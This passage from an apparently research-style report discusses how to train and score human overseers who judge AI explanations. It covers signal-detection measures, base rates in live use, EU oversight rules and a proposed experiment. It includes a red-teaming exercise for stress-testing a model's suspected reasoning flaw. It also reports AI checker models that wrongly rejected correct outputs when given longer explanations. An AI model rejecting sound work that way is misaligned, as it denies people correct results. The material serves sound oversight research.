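Answering first helped in the mathematics experiment, where people then saw the correct answer, but not in the nutrition experiment. *Verification Learning Theory* also cites an experiment in which people relied on an AI less when they had to judge before seeing its answer. Asking trainees how sure they are may also help, but this is a guess based on the finding that people tend to correct the errors they were most confident about.

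It is also a guess that asking trainees for evidence against the AI's reason would work. In the violin example, a trainee might write that the argument fails if the mute lowers the frequency even when the amplitude stays the same. Writing this requires working out what the argument depends on, as in a check-requiring task. Trainers could use multiple-choice answers instead, which would also help them diagnose mistakes. In the sports-drink example, a trainee who picks "younger athletes" has looked at who took part but misjudged what would help. One who picks "ten weeks instead of eight" has looked at the wrong feature.

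Independent correction has the best support, because people in the nutrition experiment learned much more when a confirmed result came with the explanation. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) report in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* that detailed feedback helped trainees more than hearing only the outcome. The correction should come immediately, because a delay removed the benefit of guessing in some of the word-pair experiments.

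The explanations come from several AI models and a few people, and different trainees practise on different sets. This variety is meant to limit shared errors. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports hospital experiments in which AI help during training was associated with such errors. That evidence is thin, and no experiment has tested whether variety helps. In the last session, all the explanations come from the model the trainees will oversee, so they can learn its weaknesses.

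Each session opens with a short test. Trainees solve five new problems without the AI, to measure their own ability in physics, and then judge 20 new AI answers without being corrected. They have not practised for three weeks, so the scores show what they have retained. The three-week gap is based on research on spacing, which tested people on facts. Trainees take a longer test of both skills three months after the last session.

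### An exercise for red-teamers

Red-teamers could practise turning a suspect explanation into a prediction and then testing it. Suppose a trainee reads the violin argument and suspects that the AI confuses amplitude with frequency. The trainee writes 20 problems in which amplitude and frequency change in opposite directions, and 20 similar problems in which they change in the same direction. Before giving them to the AI, the trainee records a prediction that it will get at least five more wrong in the first set than in the second.

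If the prediction holds, the trainee has found a failure and a plausible cause. If the AI does equally well on both sets, the bad argument may not have determined its answer, and the trainee has to look for another cause. Recording the prediction beforehand stops people from counting any odd result as a success. An instructor should check the 40 answers independently, since a trainee who makes the same mistake as the AI would mark its wrong answers as correct.

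This exercise is speculative. The closest evidence for it comes from the heatmap experiments, but participants in those experiments predicted an AI's answers to cases chosen for them, whereas a red-teamer has to invent the cases.

A trainer could score red-teamers by giving them a few hours with each of several models, all but one with known defects. The remaining model should have none of these defects, so that the trainer can also see who reports a defect that isn't there. The kind of defect should differ from model to model, because in the space-capsule experiments, practice with one kind of failure didn't help people catch another.

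### When to leave flawed explanations out

Trainers should not use a flawed explanation if:

- they can't establish what is true
- the trainees don't know enough to find the flaw, even with a hint
- nobody can correct it before the session ends
- someone might act on it before the trainer has marked it as false.

Trainers can check the first condition by having two experts mark each explanation separately and dropping any case they still disagree on after discussion. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's scores in their study of teaching videos, then discarded eight of them, almost a quarter, as invalid test items. A trainer would probably lose a similar share.

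Some cases have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a company that sells an AI system for choosing job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether an overseer at an employer using the system has to accept that definition of fairness. Trainees can still discuss such a case and practise referring it to whoever has to decide, but the trainer shouldn't mark their verdicts as right or wrong.

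To check the second condition, the trainer could first tell a few trainees which paragraph contains the flaw and ask them to find it. If most can't, the group needs a lesson on the subject before it sees the flawed version. The main reason for this rule is the beginners who rarely noticed logic errors in programs, but the cut-off of "most" is a guess. If a flaw fails any of the conditions, trainers who have a sound explanation can use that instead, with a question that requires trainees to check it.

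### Separating skill from suspicion

A trainee who flags more outputs will usually catch more errors, even without having learned anything. Trainers therefore need two scores. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person tells wrong outputs from sound ones. Response bias, written c, measures how readily they flag any output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people checking AI-assisted work:

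*d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound outputs flagged)*

*c = −½ × [z(share of errors caught) + z(share of sound outputs flagged)]*

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 44% becomes −0.15 and 10% becomes −1.28. The experts who judged teaching videos caught 44% of errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of −0.15 + 1.28, or 1.13. A d′ of zero would mean that they flagged sound and wrong outputs equally often. Their c was 0.72, and a positive c means that people lean towards accepting outputs.

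Suppose three trainees start with those rates and then take a course:

| | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone before the course | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Ana afterwards | 64% | 22% | 1.13 | 0.21 |
| Ben afterwards | 64% | 10% | 1.64 | 0.46 |
| Carla afterwards | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

All three catch more errors, but only Ben has become better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Ana has become more suspicious, and Carla catches the most errors but has become worse at telling the two kinds of output apart.

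Real courses can produce results like Ana's. In the Bad News game, people learn about misinformation by pretending to spread it. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, had 353 students rate posts before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Bad News lowered belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51. Students who played it became more sceptical but not clearly better at telling true posts from false ones.

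Other evidence on this kind of training is more favourable. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. With so many people, their analysis could have detected improvements too small to show up in Graham's study.

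An apparent improvement can also come from an easier second test. An earlier study of the game in India found that players discriminated better afterwards, but they all saw one set of headlines before playing and another set after. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the study with 150 people and swapped the sets for about half of them. Discrimination no longer improved significantly. A trainer with two tests should give half the trainees test A first and the other half test B first.

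Longer explanations might also make overseers more suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations that came with accounts of how another AI had chosen them. The models caught almost every error however detailed the account was, but more detail made some of them reject more correct recommendations. The worst-affected model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Nobody knows whether people would react this way, but a trainer can guard against it by making sound and flawed explanations about equally long.

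On a short test, a trainee may catch every error or raise no false alarms, which makes z infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of outputs flagged and 1 to the total, so ten errors caught out of ten counts as 10.5 out of 11. A larger problem is that scores vary by chance. On a test of 40 outputs with 12 errors, the 95% interval around a d′ of 1.13 runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.1. Such a test can compare large groups, but reliably ranking individual trainees would take several tests.

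### What the same scores mean at work

An evaluator with the same d′ and c in both settings can look accurate during practice but raise mostly false alarms on the job, because real errors are rarer there. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs if an evaluator always catches 44% of errors and flags 10% of sound outputs.

| | Practice, 30% wrong | Live use, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 20 |
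| Errors caught | 132 | about 9 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 70 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 65% | 8% |

The evaluator is equally skilled in both columns. Even though Ben improved, only about 12% of his alarms would be correct in live use. To catch 44% of errors and have half of the alarms be correct, an evaluator would have to flag fewer than 1% of sound outputs, which requires a d′ of about 2.2.

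It may be acceptable for most flags to be false alarms if a second person can check them quickly. At five minutes each, checking all 107 flagged outputs would take about nine hours. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how bad it is to miss an error or raise a false alarm. By this formula, at these rates, the evaluator's threshold is about right during practice if the two mistakes are equally bad, and in live use if missing an error is around 22 times as bad as a false alarm. Trainers should therefore tell trainees how bad each mistake is, as well as how often to expect errors.

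*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that hits and false alarms both fall when targets are rare, so the 8% figure is not a forecast. Evaluators might waste less time on sound outputs but miss more than 11 of the 20 errors. An organisation can find out only by having someone independently check a sample of the outputs its evaluators accepted.

### What official guidance says about competence

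European law requires competent overseers but doesn't set a test for them. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, covered only which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply was to follow. These rules wouldn't necessarily cover the physics evaluators, who are testing a general language model.

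Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that organisations could show compliance with a checklist or by testing their overseers. A checklist might include the statement that an overseer "has received adequate training". A test would have overseers monitor a system for a set time and measure whether they detect its errors and correctly override them. Langer and colleagues see testing as the way to show that oversight works, but they warn that it takes expertise and money, that results may not apply to other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat it. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding tests where the checklist's results aren't clear enough.

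A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of whether overseers "are adequately trained to recognise these risks", but an employer could answer yes after giving them a one-hour lecture. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models the legal side of oversight, describes a record of training as a poor proxy for effective oversight. An overseer's d′ and c on new cases would be better evidence, although no regulator appears to require them.

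For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. An employer could train the two on different sets of explanations so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to test the programme would randomly assign people to five kinds of practice on the same physics problems, for the same total time:

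| Group | AI explanations | Task | Independent correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | Solve the problem | Yes |
| Correct | All sound | Judge the answer | Yes |
| Flawed, corrected | 30% flawed | Judge the answer | Yes |
| Flawed, uncorrected | 30% flawed | Judge the answer | No |
| Check-requiring | All sound | Say what would change the answer | Yes |

Comparing the two flawed groups would show whether correction prevents harm. Comparing the corrected group with the correct group would show whether seeing flaws adds anything. Comparing the corrected group with the check-requiring group would show whether a safer task works as well. The group without AI would show whether any of these methods works better than ordinary physics practice. The researchers should tell everyone who sees AI explanations that AI models make mistakes, without giving an error rate, so that the warning is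 the same across groups.

Everyone would take the main test six weeks after the last session. They would solve new problems alone, then judge 40 new answers from the practice model and 40 from a model they had never seen. On some problems, a false reason from practice should seem to apply, so that the test can detect bias transmission. Every group must see the same share of wrong answers, just as Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) tested all their trainees on emails of which 20% were phishing. The main outcome would be d′ (how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) on the new model's answers, with c (their tendency to accept or reject answers) reported separately.

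The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that is 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average trainee from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs:

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175 people*

Five groups of 175 would need 875 people. If 27% dropped out, as in the month-long news study, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,200. Correcting for four main comparisons would raise the group size to about 250, before allowing for dropouts.

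Even that many participants could be too few. In earlier research, studying erroneous examples improved learning by an average of only 0.136 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small would take about 850 people per group. Showing that two kinds of practice differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction would take about 190 people per group if the true difference were zero.

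Few companies could find 875 people who know enough physics. A company that has already decided to use AI in training could start with only the corrected and check-requiring groups, which would take about 350 people before dropouts. Comparing them would help the company decide whether to show trainees flawed explanations.
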